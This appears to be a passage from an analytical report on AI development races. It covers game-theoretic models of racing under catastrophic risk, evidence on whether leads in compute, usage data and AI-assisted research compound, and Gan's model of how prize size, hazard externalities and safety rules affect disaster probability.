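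### Doubts about the danger and about rivals

The risk of disaster restrains a competitor only if holding back makes the disaster less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a race in which each side expects the other to deploy a dangerous AI anyway. If waiting would not avert the disaster, a competitor expects the same harm whether it waits or deploys, so its decision depends only on the prize for winning. Even a smaller accident that served as a warning would therefore not stop the race.

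The same paper contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, who find that cooperation can be stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of moving first. It attributes the difference to timing, because the RAND model describes a choice made before the race starts. Timing alone cannot explain the disagreement, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader can reduce the danger even in the middle of a race, since a follower that is still behind adds none. The cancellation argument is therefore strongest when a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, and weaker when the leader is well ahead.

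Competitors may also disagree about the size of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, but suppose one believes it is 0.4 and the other 0.9. With the original cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, the first firm will race whatever the other does. The second would have preferred to pace together, but it will race too because its rival always races. Even if it thought the hazard was above 1, it would gain nothing by slowing down once it was behind, because the leader alone would determine the danger. So one sceptical firm can start a race. In Gan's model too, restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule.

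Firms can end up racing even if none of them is sceptical of the risk, because each may suspect that its rival is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each worry their rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium between two firms that are willing to stop ends in disaster, although both would have stopped if they had been sure of each other. With more trust, there is also an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, but racing remains one too. A permanent race between them becomes unlikely only when trust is high.

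The hardest case for the theory of shared restraint is a developer that fears a disaster but thinks its rival is much more likely to cause one. Suppose it believes that its own AI would have a 2% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20% chance, and that each is equally likely to finish first. It then puts the overall risk at 11%. Finishing first would cut that to 2%, so racing looks like a safety measure, and the worse the potential disaster, the stronger the reason to race. Two developers can believe this about each other, though at least one of them must be wrong.

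The belief justifies racing only if the developer can hurry without becoming dangerous itself. If cutting its tests raised its chance of finishing first to 60% but also raised its own risk to 15%, the overall risk would rise to 17%. Racing would reduce the overall risk only if the developer kept its own risk below 5%.

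## Whether leads in compute, data and users compound

How a lead affects safety depends largely on whether the lead grows or fades. Recent economic models show how strong the feedback from revenue, data and AI-assisted research would have to be for a lead to widen. The AI companies' record gives only partial evidence of how strong that feedback is, because they keep many of the relevant figures private.

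### A model of widening gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. Both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when being ahead widens the gap faster than the follower's imitation and investment can close it.

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: x for the quality of their technology, z for how widely they use AI (deployment), and h for the hardware that runs it. A fourth gap, y, is the difference in income per person. Sytsma measures all of them in logarithms, so a gap of 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the leader's advantage, so a fourfold advantage becomes sixteenfold.

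The gaps change each year as follows:

- change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)
- change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)
- change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The term with τ applies only when z is larger than h, that is, when the leader lacks the hardware for all the AI it wants to use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which begins to fade after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
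| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if rivals catch up, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than enough to offset this | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
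| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much an income gap adds to the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If businesses quickly invest in other equipment wherever AI has made it more productive, the income gap equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is scarce. Slower investment delays the gap but cannot stop it from widening when hardware is plentiful.

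### Pulling away without self-improving AI

Suppose λx is negative, so the follower gradually catches up in technology. The leader can still pull away if a gap in one area widens the gap in another strongly enough.

When hardware is plentiful, the feedback runs between technology and deployment. If the deployment gap stayed at z, the technology gap would settle where learning from use added as much as catching up removed, at x = βz/(−λx). That technology gap would in turn support a deployment gap of ρx/(−λz). After one trip around the loop, a deployment gap of z therefore supports one of z·βρ/(λx·λz). If this is larger than z, both gaps keep widening, which gives the first condition:

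β·ρ > λx·λz

When hardware is scarce, a bloc learns only from the AI it can actually run, so the technology gap settles at βh/(−λx). The hardware gap depends on income, which equals x + h, so its yearly change is μx + (λh + μ)h. The same reasoning gives the second condition:

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

The first condition describes the data loop, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Under the second condition, the leader earns more, buys more hardware, runs more AI and learns more from running it, so a hardware shortage can protect the leader instead of holding it back.

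Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of values. The "stable gap" has moderate catch-up rates (all three λs are −0.15), with β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. The "development flywheel" has faster catch-up (−0.2) but much stronger feedback, with β = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1. The last column of the table follows from the model's equations.

| Example | Hardware | Left side of the condition | Right side | What the logarithmic gaps eventually do |
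|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | Plentiful | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Double about every 5 years |
| Stable gap | Scarce | 0.01 | 0.015 | Halve about every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | Plentiful | 0.81 | 0.04 | Double about every year |
| Development flywheel | Scarce | 0.09 | 0.02 | Double about every 4.5 years |

The gap is stable only if hardware is scarce, as Sytsma intended. With plentiful hardware, the same parameter values would let the leader pull away. Even with scarce hardware, the gap closes so slowly that the leader would keep most of its lead for 20 years, and raising μ from 0.05 to about 0.065 would make the gap widen.

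Sytsma ties μ to the share of national income that goes into AI infrastructure, so values of 0.05 or more represent an enormous investment. World spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about $410 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of world output. With μ at 0.004 and the other stable-gap values unchanged, β would have to exceed 5 to meet the second condition, but Sytsma's range only goes up to 1. If spending rose to 1% of output, β would still have to exceed 2. Between countries, the reinvestment loop therefore requires either far more investment than in 2025 or followers that catch up very slowly.

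### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above, varying the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Depending on those two settings, the blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, and the leader reached a hundredfold income advantage within 20 years in 39% to 62%. In the remaining runs, the gap grew so slowly that the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

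A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how many runs converged. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%. In this model, whether a lead compounds depends on the strength of the feedback, while the initial lead mostly affects how large the gap gets in 20 years.

Technology reinforced itself (λx was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96%. Hardware reinvestment drove the gap in another 80 runs, and the data loop alone drove it in 2. The data loop rarely produces such a gap alone because a leader that keeps deploying more AI soon runs short of hardware, and its income then determines how fast it can expand.

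These percentages are shares of assumed values, not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, had a positive value. A positive value means that technology is self-reinforcing, and it always makes the gaps widen in this model. Of those runs, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the roughly 1,500 others. Which of these two rates is more relevant depends on how likely the reader thinks it is that AI research will reinforce a lead.

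The upper limit for λx is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, then assumes that half of this progress matters for overall technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of its extra speed despite imitation. The result is close to 0.5. However, this calculation describes a constant speed advantage, which would widen the logarithmic gap by the same amount every year. A positive λx makes the gap widen faster as it grows, which is a much stronger assumption.

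The type of feedback also affects how well a follower can respond. In further simulations, Sytsma let the follower slow the leader's research and hardware expansion once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Strong measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of cases with it. Acting earlier worked better. A shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. A follower that expects technology to reinforce itself therefore has reason to move against the leader while the gap is still small, which could make the early part of a race more hostile.

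The results may not carry over to companies. Reinvestment could be stronger between companies, because a company can spend most of its income on compute, unlike a country. But staff, suppliers and customers move more easily between companies than between rival blocs, which would close the gaps faster. The results also depend on followers catching up at constant rates. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

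Sytsma's model also leaves out safety. It assumes that AGI does what its operators want and stays under their control, so no accident can end the race and neither bloc spends anything on preventing one. The model can help predict whether a lead will grow, but not whether the leader will use that lead to be more careful.

### How long leads in capability have lasted

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many AI test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the model kept the highest score for about a year. OpenAI's o1 has had the longest lead since then, at just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top-scoring model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept the top score for about seven weeks.

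These figures somewhat overstate how often companies overtake one another. A model also loses the top spot when its own developer releases a better one, and developers now release models more often. A company could keep its lead for a year with a series of models that each led for two months.

Individual models' scores give a better idea of how long a company's lead lasts. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7, about five points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than three weeks earlier. Eight weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro again led Anthropic's latest public model by five points, and in June Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic made up a five-point gap in about two months twice in seven months, so OpenAI's lead did not compound over that period, at least among released models.

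Leads between countries have been more stable. Epoch AI found that every model to set a new high on the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed by a similar amount. China's DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) scored about as well as a closed American model released seven and a half months earlier. The delay was about five months for Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) and about seven for GLM-5.2 (June 2026). These delays are close to the average since 2023 and have not clearly lengthened.

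A constant delay is weak evidence against compounding, because more effective copying may be offsetting growth in the leader's advantages in compute and research. If the leader then stopped the copying, the delay could begin to lengthen even though nothing else had changed.

Epoch's index also covers few unreleased models, so if a leader withholds its best model, the public scores make its lead look shorter than it is.

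### From revenue to compute

In the financial loop, a better model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic as a notable exception. According to the paper, investors, not customers, still fund most of frontier developers' spending.

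Outside money can weaken the loop. Suppose the leader earns 30 and the follower earns 10, and each raises another 60 from investors. The leader then has 90 to spend and the follower 70, so a threefold advantage in revenue becomes an advantage of about 1.3-fold in spending. If investors instead give each company twice its revenue, the budgets are 90 and 30, and the leader keeps its full advantage. How much a lead in revenue adds to a lead in compute depends on how much investors give challengers. Investors who expect leads to compound will favour the leader, which would itself help leads compound.

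Anthropic shows that a challenger can raise enough money to compete. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several months before Anthropic released Claude, and quickly attracted far more users. Despite OpenAI's early lead in customers and revenue, Anthropic's models were roughly level with OpenAI's on Epoch's index by mid-2026. One company's success doesn't show that others could repeat it, because competing has since become much more expensive.

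Rapid growth in compute does not by itself widen a lead either. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If every developer's compute grows at that rate, a follower with half the leader's compute always has what the leader had seven months earlier. The absolute difference in their compute doubles every seven months, but the ratio and the delay stay the same.

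More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch's table includes a speculative estimate that xAI used over seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. GPT-5 still scored higher, with 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about one-seventh of GPT-5's training compute.

Followers can match a leader's earlier results with less compute because better methods keep reducing the amount needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that this amount falls to between a third and a tenth of its previous level each year. At that rate, a follower seven months behind would need between about a quarter and a half of the compute the leader used. Only followers that know the new methods would need less compute, so the reduction depends on how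 quickly those methods spread.

The leader's compute still helps it find those methods first. According to another estimate in the same paper, only about 10% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A developer with twice the compute can test more ideas, but a follower can skip many of those experiments if it learns which ideas worked. This is a reason to expect a large compute advantage to produce a steady lead of some months rather than a growing one, as long as the results keep leaking.

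The balance could change if money or electricity ran short. Cunningham and colleagues think that power, capital or slow economic growth may limit future increases in compute. A shortage would hurt developers that depend on investors more than it would hurt those with large revenues, so current revenue may become more important.

### Data from users

There is much less evidence about the value of usage data. Sytsma lets β, the effect of wider use on technology, range from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured it for AGI. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates even of what developers spend on data. They ask companies to publish this spending and suggest estimating part of it from data suppliers' sales.

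Web search is the closest established case, because search engines use people's clicks to improve their results. Extra users are likely to help most with rare queries. Suppose one engine handles a billion searches a day and another handles ten million. A query that makes up one in a million searches reaches the larger engine 1,000 times a day and the smaller one 10 times, so both may soon have enough clicks to show which results people prefer. A query that makes up one in a billion reaches the larger engine about once a day and the smaller one about once every hundred days.

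A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 it ordered the company to share part of its search index and some data on user behaviour with qualified competitors. If this data greatly improves competitors' results and customers switch to them, that will suggest that usage data had protected Google's lead. If the results improve but few switch, habit and default settings probably matter more.

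Search engines may be a poor guide to how much AI models gain from user data, though. A click shows fairly directly which result a person preferred. A conversation with an AI model is harder to learn from, because a user who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up. Coding assistants provide clearer feedback, since a program either passes its tests or fails them, but an AI developer can generate many such tasks without customers. Usage data should therefore be most valuable for work that is hard to simulate and whose results are easy to judge.

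Newer methods may also make data less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others, who argue that most progress in algorithms has let models learn more from the same data. If so, a follower needs fewer examples than the leader did to reach the same level. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite researchers who expect a shortage of high-quality data to slow progress. Such a shortage would make a large stock of private usage data more valuable.

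So far, AI companies' track records offer little evidence of a strong data loop. OpenAI had the most widely used chatbot, and its rivals still caught up. Its data may have helped, but not enough to offset their better methods or greater focus on particular tasks. A data advantage could also appear within a single field, such as law or medicine, while the companies' overall scores remained close. Hagiu and Wright found that data protects an incumbent only if the returns to data do not run out too early. That is the right test, but nobody has published the numbers needed to apply it to frontier models.

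### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does much of the programming at the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models, although the models cannot yet design and build a successor without people. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and people now struggle to review it as fast as Claude writes it.

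This bottleneck limits how much research speeds up when AI makes writing code faster. If writing code takes half of a research project's time and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project takes 56% of its original time, so research is 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would be only twice as fast until something also sped up the other half.

Reported gains vary accordingly with what people measure. Cunningham and colleagues list several:

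- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.
- Technical workers in a survey by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

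The first and last of these measure activity, which can grow much faster than useful results, and the other two rest on people's own estimates. The companies also benefit if investors believe that AI is speeding up their research. In tests, AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps accelerating without more researchers or compute. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed one: the return on research effort, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capability.

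In their rough calibration, the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have both tripled each year, so research effort has had to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep the pace steady. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. For AI alone to keep up the pace, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half, and the product of the three quantities is about 0.6.

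The threshold also determines whether a lead in algorithms grows or shrinks, an implication of the formula that Cunningham and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose two developers have the same researchers and compute, but one has algorithms that are twice as efficient. Below the threshold, the leader's better AI does not fully make up for the greater difficulty of its next discoveries, so its algorithms improve at a slower rate than the follower's and its relative advantage shrinks. Above the threshold, the leader's algorithms improve faster and its advantage grows. On these estimates, AI-assisted research was not enough by itself to make a lead compound.

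Well before AI-assisted research becomes self-sustaining, it can enlarge a lead that has another cause, such as higher revenue or investment. At a feedback strength of 0.6, it multiplies the long-run effect of growth in other research inputs by about 2.4. A developer whose staff and compute grew 10 percentage points a year faster than its rival's would eventually improve its algorithms about 24 points a year faster.

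Money also feeds back into research, but the calibration leaves this out because Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly. In the fuller version of their condition, these financial loops would have to supply the missing 0.4. Spending on training compute could do this alone if it rose by about 6% for each point on Epoch's index. Between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the index's top score rose at about 16 points a year. At that rate, revenue that triples every year would grow by about 7% per point.

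This comparison overstates the loop's strength because it attributes all revenue growth to better models, when some of it came from customers who were slow to adopt AI. No market can triple every year for long, either. The comparison also covers the whole industry, and if every company's revenue grows equally fast, the race speeds up but nobody's lead widens.

Cunningham and colleagues call their estimates very uncertain, and think the gain per point has been rising. Cunningham and Whitfill (METR, 2026) say the most uncertain link is the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They see several reasons why an acceleration could fade, but think the evidence for each is too weak to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

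One such reason is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55%, a 1.8-fold improvement, and further work on that step can never raise the total improvement above twofold. A leader relying on such gains would pull ahead for a while and then stall, giving followers time to catch up. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a broader version of this argument. It predicts that friction and repetition will increase as developers add more AI agents, making progress look more linear than exponential.

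AI could also become much better at AI research without improving as fast at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that most customers pay for. A lead could then compound in research while the leader's products and revenue stayed close to its rivals'. A company could also be ahead in customers but behind in the research that will produce the next models.

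### Measurements that could settle it

The most direct test is to measure how many months after the leader the follower reaches each level of capability. The lead is compounding if this delay grows from one level to the next, and the follower is catching up if it shrinks. A growing gap in scores is weaker evidence, because the gap would also grow if both developers were on the same accelerating path a fixed time apart.

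Present measurements are too coarse to show whether leads compound. Epoch's uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5's score is 158.2 to 169.2, a width equal to about eight months of progress at the recent pace. The error in comparing two models may be smaller, since they are scored on many of the same tests, but most leads between companies are only weeks or a few months.

Slow compounding would also take years to detect. At the rates in Sytsma's two examples with scarce hardware, a delay of seven months would grow to about nine and a half months after two years under the development flywheel, and would be just under seven months with a stable gap. The delay between American and Chinese models has varied between 4 and 14 months since 2023, so either result would look like ordinary variation.

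Measuring the individual feedback loops could show earlier whether a lead compounds. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. Improvements build on one another when the number is above one. It can pass one before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while it is below one, for instance because investors are paying for more compute.

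A randomised trial would be the most informative way to measure the research loop. A developer could give some of its research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same staff and compute, and compare their results. If each point on Epoch's index raised the teams' output by more than about 15%, the loop would be above the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The trial would slow the developer's progress somewhat, since half of the teams would be using a worse model.

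Testing the data loop requires a different experiment. A developer could train otherwise identical models with all, half and none of its recent usage data. If half the data gave nearly all of the improvement, a rival with fewer users would be at little disadvantage. If the second half helped as much as the first, the advantage would still be growing with the number of users.

For the financial loop, companies would have to report how much they spend on staff, experiments, training and running AI models for research, and how much of that money comes from customers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for most of these figures. One company's accounts would show how fast it was growing, but only a comparison with its rivals at the same level of capability would show whether being ahead had helped it grow faster.

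## How much a larger prize speeds up development

If leads compound, being first is worth more, so developers have more reason to hurry. Gan's model of an 18-month takeoff gives one estimate of how much faster they would go. In it, three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for capability research, with 5% going to safety research and the rest to customers. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab ruins all three.

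In this model, a lab needs four times as much compute to double its research pace. A lab that slows down also has more compute when it reaches each later stage, because its supply doubles every six months. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% therefore delays the end of the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.

At full speed, half of the danger comes from having a capable model in use and half from training a more capable one. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts both kinds of danger by nearly two-thirds for every later model. At each level of capability, a lab that slows down knows more about safety but is exposed to the danger for more months.

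### The price of one more month

Gan adds up the hazard over the whole takeoff. A total of H gives a disaster probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives a 75% chance of disaster. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which this total falls if every lab takes one month longer. If V is 8.3%, an extra month lowers the total by 0.083, which reduces the probability of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

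If there is no disaster, each of the N labs has a business worth B, and the winner also gets a prize worth Π. The prize's share of the industry's total value is π = Π/(Π + N·B). The contest's sensitivity to a head start is κ, and each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning.

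Suppose that the labs are level and one of them speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. This has three effects on it:

- The total hazard rises by V/N, because only one of the N labs has become more dangerous.
- The lab gains r, its monthly discount rate, because it gets its money a month sooner.
- Its better odds of winning raise its expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N.

The lab keeps speeding up until the added danger cancels out both gains. Setting V/N equal to r + κ(N − 1)π/N and multiplying by N gives

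V = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if V is at least this large.

The baseline has three labs, an r of 0.25% a month, and a prize worth three times each lab's business, which makes π one half. With B at 1 and Π at 3, a lab level with its rivals has an expected payoff of 1 + 3/3 = 2. Finishing a month earlier raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of that payoff. Adding the 0.25% from earlier income and multiplying by three gives the hurdle of about 8.3%.

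Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together. One of them still wins the prize, and each benefits from the full fall in hazard, so the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%. Of the difference between the two hurdles, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize and 0.5 come from the hazard externality, because a racing lab ignores the danger it creates for the other two.

| Scenario | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
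|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that follows the common rule does almost no capability research relative to its size. It still finishes after 69 months because by then it has nearly 3,000 times as much compute as at the start. If the rule could delay the takeoff by no more than a year, the best common share would be 7.7%, and the probability of disaster would be 47%. The rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes the public's losses from a disaster and customers' benefits from better AI.

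### A weaker or a stronger contest

Gan's model has no self-reinforcing lead, but a more sensitive contest can stand in for one, because a month's head start then has a larger effect on who wins. The next table combines several of Gan's cases. The hurdles and two of the takeoff lengths follow from the model's formulas.

| Sensitivity of the contest (κ) | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
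|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 19% below the baseline | 6.8% | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| Baseline | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 9% above the baseline | 8.9% | 75% | 16 months | 79% |
| Twice the baseline | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The contest strongly affects the share of compute that labs spend on research, but once they are racing, it has much less effect on the length of the takeoff. Doubling κ ends the takeoff only about three months sooner, because labs that already spend half their compute on research cannot go much faster. Halving κ delays the end by 11 months and lowers the probability of disaster by 26 percentage points. If these figures are roughly right, weakening a compounding lead would make the race much safer, while strengthening it would make an already dangerous race only slightly worse.

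A smaller prize has the same effect as a less sensitive contest. If the prize is worth as much as each lab's business instead of three times as much, the labs again spend about 8% of their compute on research. If it is worth six times as much, the formula gives a hurdle of about 10.8%, which is enough to make them spend 95%, the maximum.

The size of the prize matters only relative to B, which the losers also keep. If a growing market doubled both, the hurdle would stay the same. Rapid growth of the AI industry therefore speeds up the race in this model only if the winner gains proportionally more than the others. A compounding lead would probably give the winner this disproportionate gain, and it might also reduce what the losers keep.

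The labs in these scenarios start level. Applying Gan's payoff formula to a lab that is ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other, shows how a lead would change the labs' incentives. The table shows how much each lab's expected payoff would rise from better odds of winning if that lab arrived a month earlier.

| Lead | Leader, baseline κ | Each follower, baseline κ | Leader, κ doubled | Each follower, κ doubled |
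|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 year | 2.1% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 3 years | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Doubling κ makes speed twice as valuable when the labs are level but almost worthless when one is three years ahead. This is the discouragement effect again, and it suggests that a compounding lead would make labs hurry more in a close race and less in a lopsided one. Recent leads between companies have lasted weeks or months, so the first row describes them best. The table shows only what each lab would gain from hurrying, because labs in Gan's model choose their research share once and cannot adjust it when a gap opens.

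### Two causes that multiply each other

How much of the danger comes from the contest, and how much from the hazard externality? Gan removes each of them in turn.

| | Speed affects who wins | Speed does not affect who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds | 50% research, 75% disaster | 0.33% research, 12% disaster |
| Each lab counts all of the hazard it adds | 3.1% research, 33% disaster | 0.06% research, 6% disaster |

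The common rule lowers the probability of disaster by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12%, which accounts for 91% of the reduction. If the labs first count all of the hazard they add, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%. In that order, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction.

The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard it adds behaves as though every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from a better chance at the prize. Either cause alone would lead the labs to spend little on research. The average over the two orders is 65%, but this is a convention for dividing up a joint effect. Concluding that 91% of the danger comes from the prize would be misleading, because a policy that made labs pay for the risk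 they impose on others could remove most of the danger without changing the prize.

### More safety research, or open publication

Governments might instead require more safety research. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on it, the probability of disaster in a race falls from 75% to 54%. The labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which cancels out part of the benefit. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If it produces 25% more knowledge, the probability falls to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at an unchanged pace. In Gan's cases with more productive safety research, the faster pace cancels out between a quarter and a third of the improvement.

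Extra safety research does not have to come at the expense of capability research, at least where customers can spare the compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies a single lab whose regulator limits how much service customers can lose. Taking compute for safety research from customers, with more taken early on, lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule that Gan tested, which also cuts capability research, lowers it by less than one percentage point more. The study leaves out rivals, who might respond by speeding up.

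The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would also limit speed. For example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's model of the race, the probability of disaster falls to 40% when every company's research share is 5%, even without additional safety research.

Open publication has an even larger effect. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them build on the same knowledge and none can get ahead, so there is no contest. The hazard externality disappears too. When one of three labs does more research, it changes everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger by a third as much as if all three had done so. Each lab therefore weighs the danger against the earlier income in the same proportion as the whole industry does, and the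 labs' average research share falls to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

This result fits the view that spillovers calm a race, but it holds only if labs publish everything immediately. If labs delay publication, the lab that made a discovery has a head start until it publishes. At Gan's value of κ, a three-month head start still improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 25%. Labs could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they publish. Gan counts only the danger that the labs' own AI escapes control or pursues the wrong goals, so the model leaves out misuse of the published findings by criminals or terrorists. The AI Futures Project relies on the same incentive for a narrower purpose. It wants companies to publish the work they do with their safety compute, because a company that secretly used this compute for capability research would supply all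 the compute but share the benefits with its competitors.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan did not measure the contest's sensitivity, κ, but chose it to match the assumption that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. The contest's 7.5 percentage points are therefore what remains of the hurdle after subtracting discounting and the hazard externality. If labs hurried for another reason, such as underestimating the danger, this method would attribute their haste to the prize. It also cannot separate κ from π, because only their product affects the hurdle.

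The risk figures have a similar weakness. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of disaster at full speed. The common rule then lowers that chance to 4%. Removing the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if done first and 20% if done second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for more of the reduction in this case.

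If the risk is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past a research share of 50%, even without the contest. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%, although the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an overall estimate that includes slower ones. If labs believe the risk is this low, a larger prize may have little to do with their speed, and shrinking it would not slow them much.

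The discount rate also matters. Gan assumes 3% a year, but a company's investors may want their money back sooner. At 12% a year, the hurdle without a contest would be 3% a month instead of 0.75%. Labs in Gan's model already face a 33% chance of disaster at a hurdle of 2.75%, so the risk would be above 33% even without the contest, compared with 12% in the baseline.

Because research shares are fixed over time, labs cannot be more cautious in the most dangerous stage. Under the common rule, the formulas imply that labs spend about 64 of the 69 months on the first half of the capability scale. They complete the second half, which carries most of the danger in a full-speed takeoff, in less than five months, compared with three when they race. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed shares because it would rather slow down late, when more capable models can help with safety research. A rule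 that changed over time could probably reach the same level of safety in fewer months.

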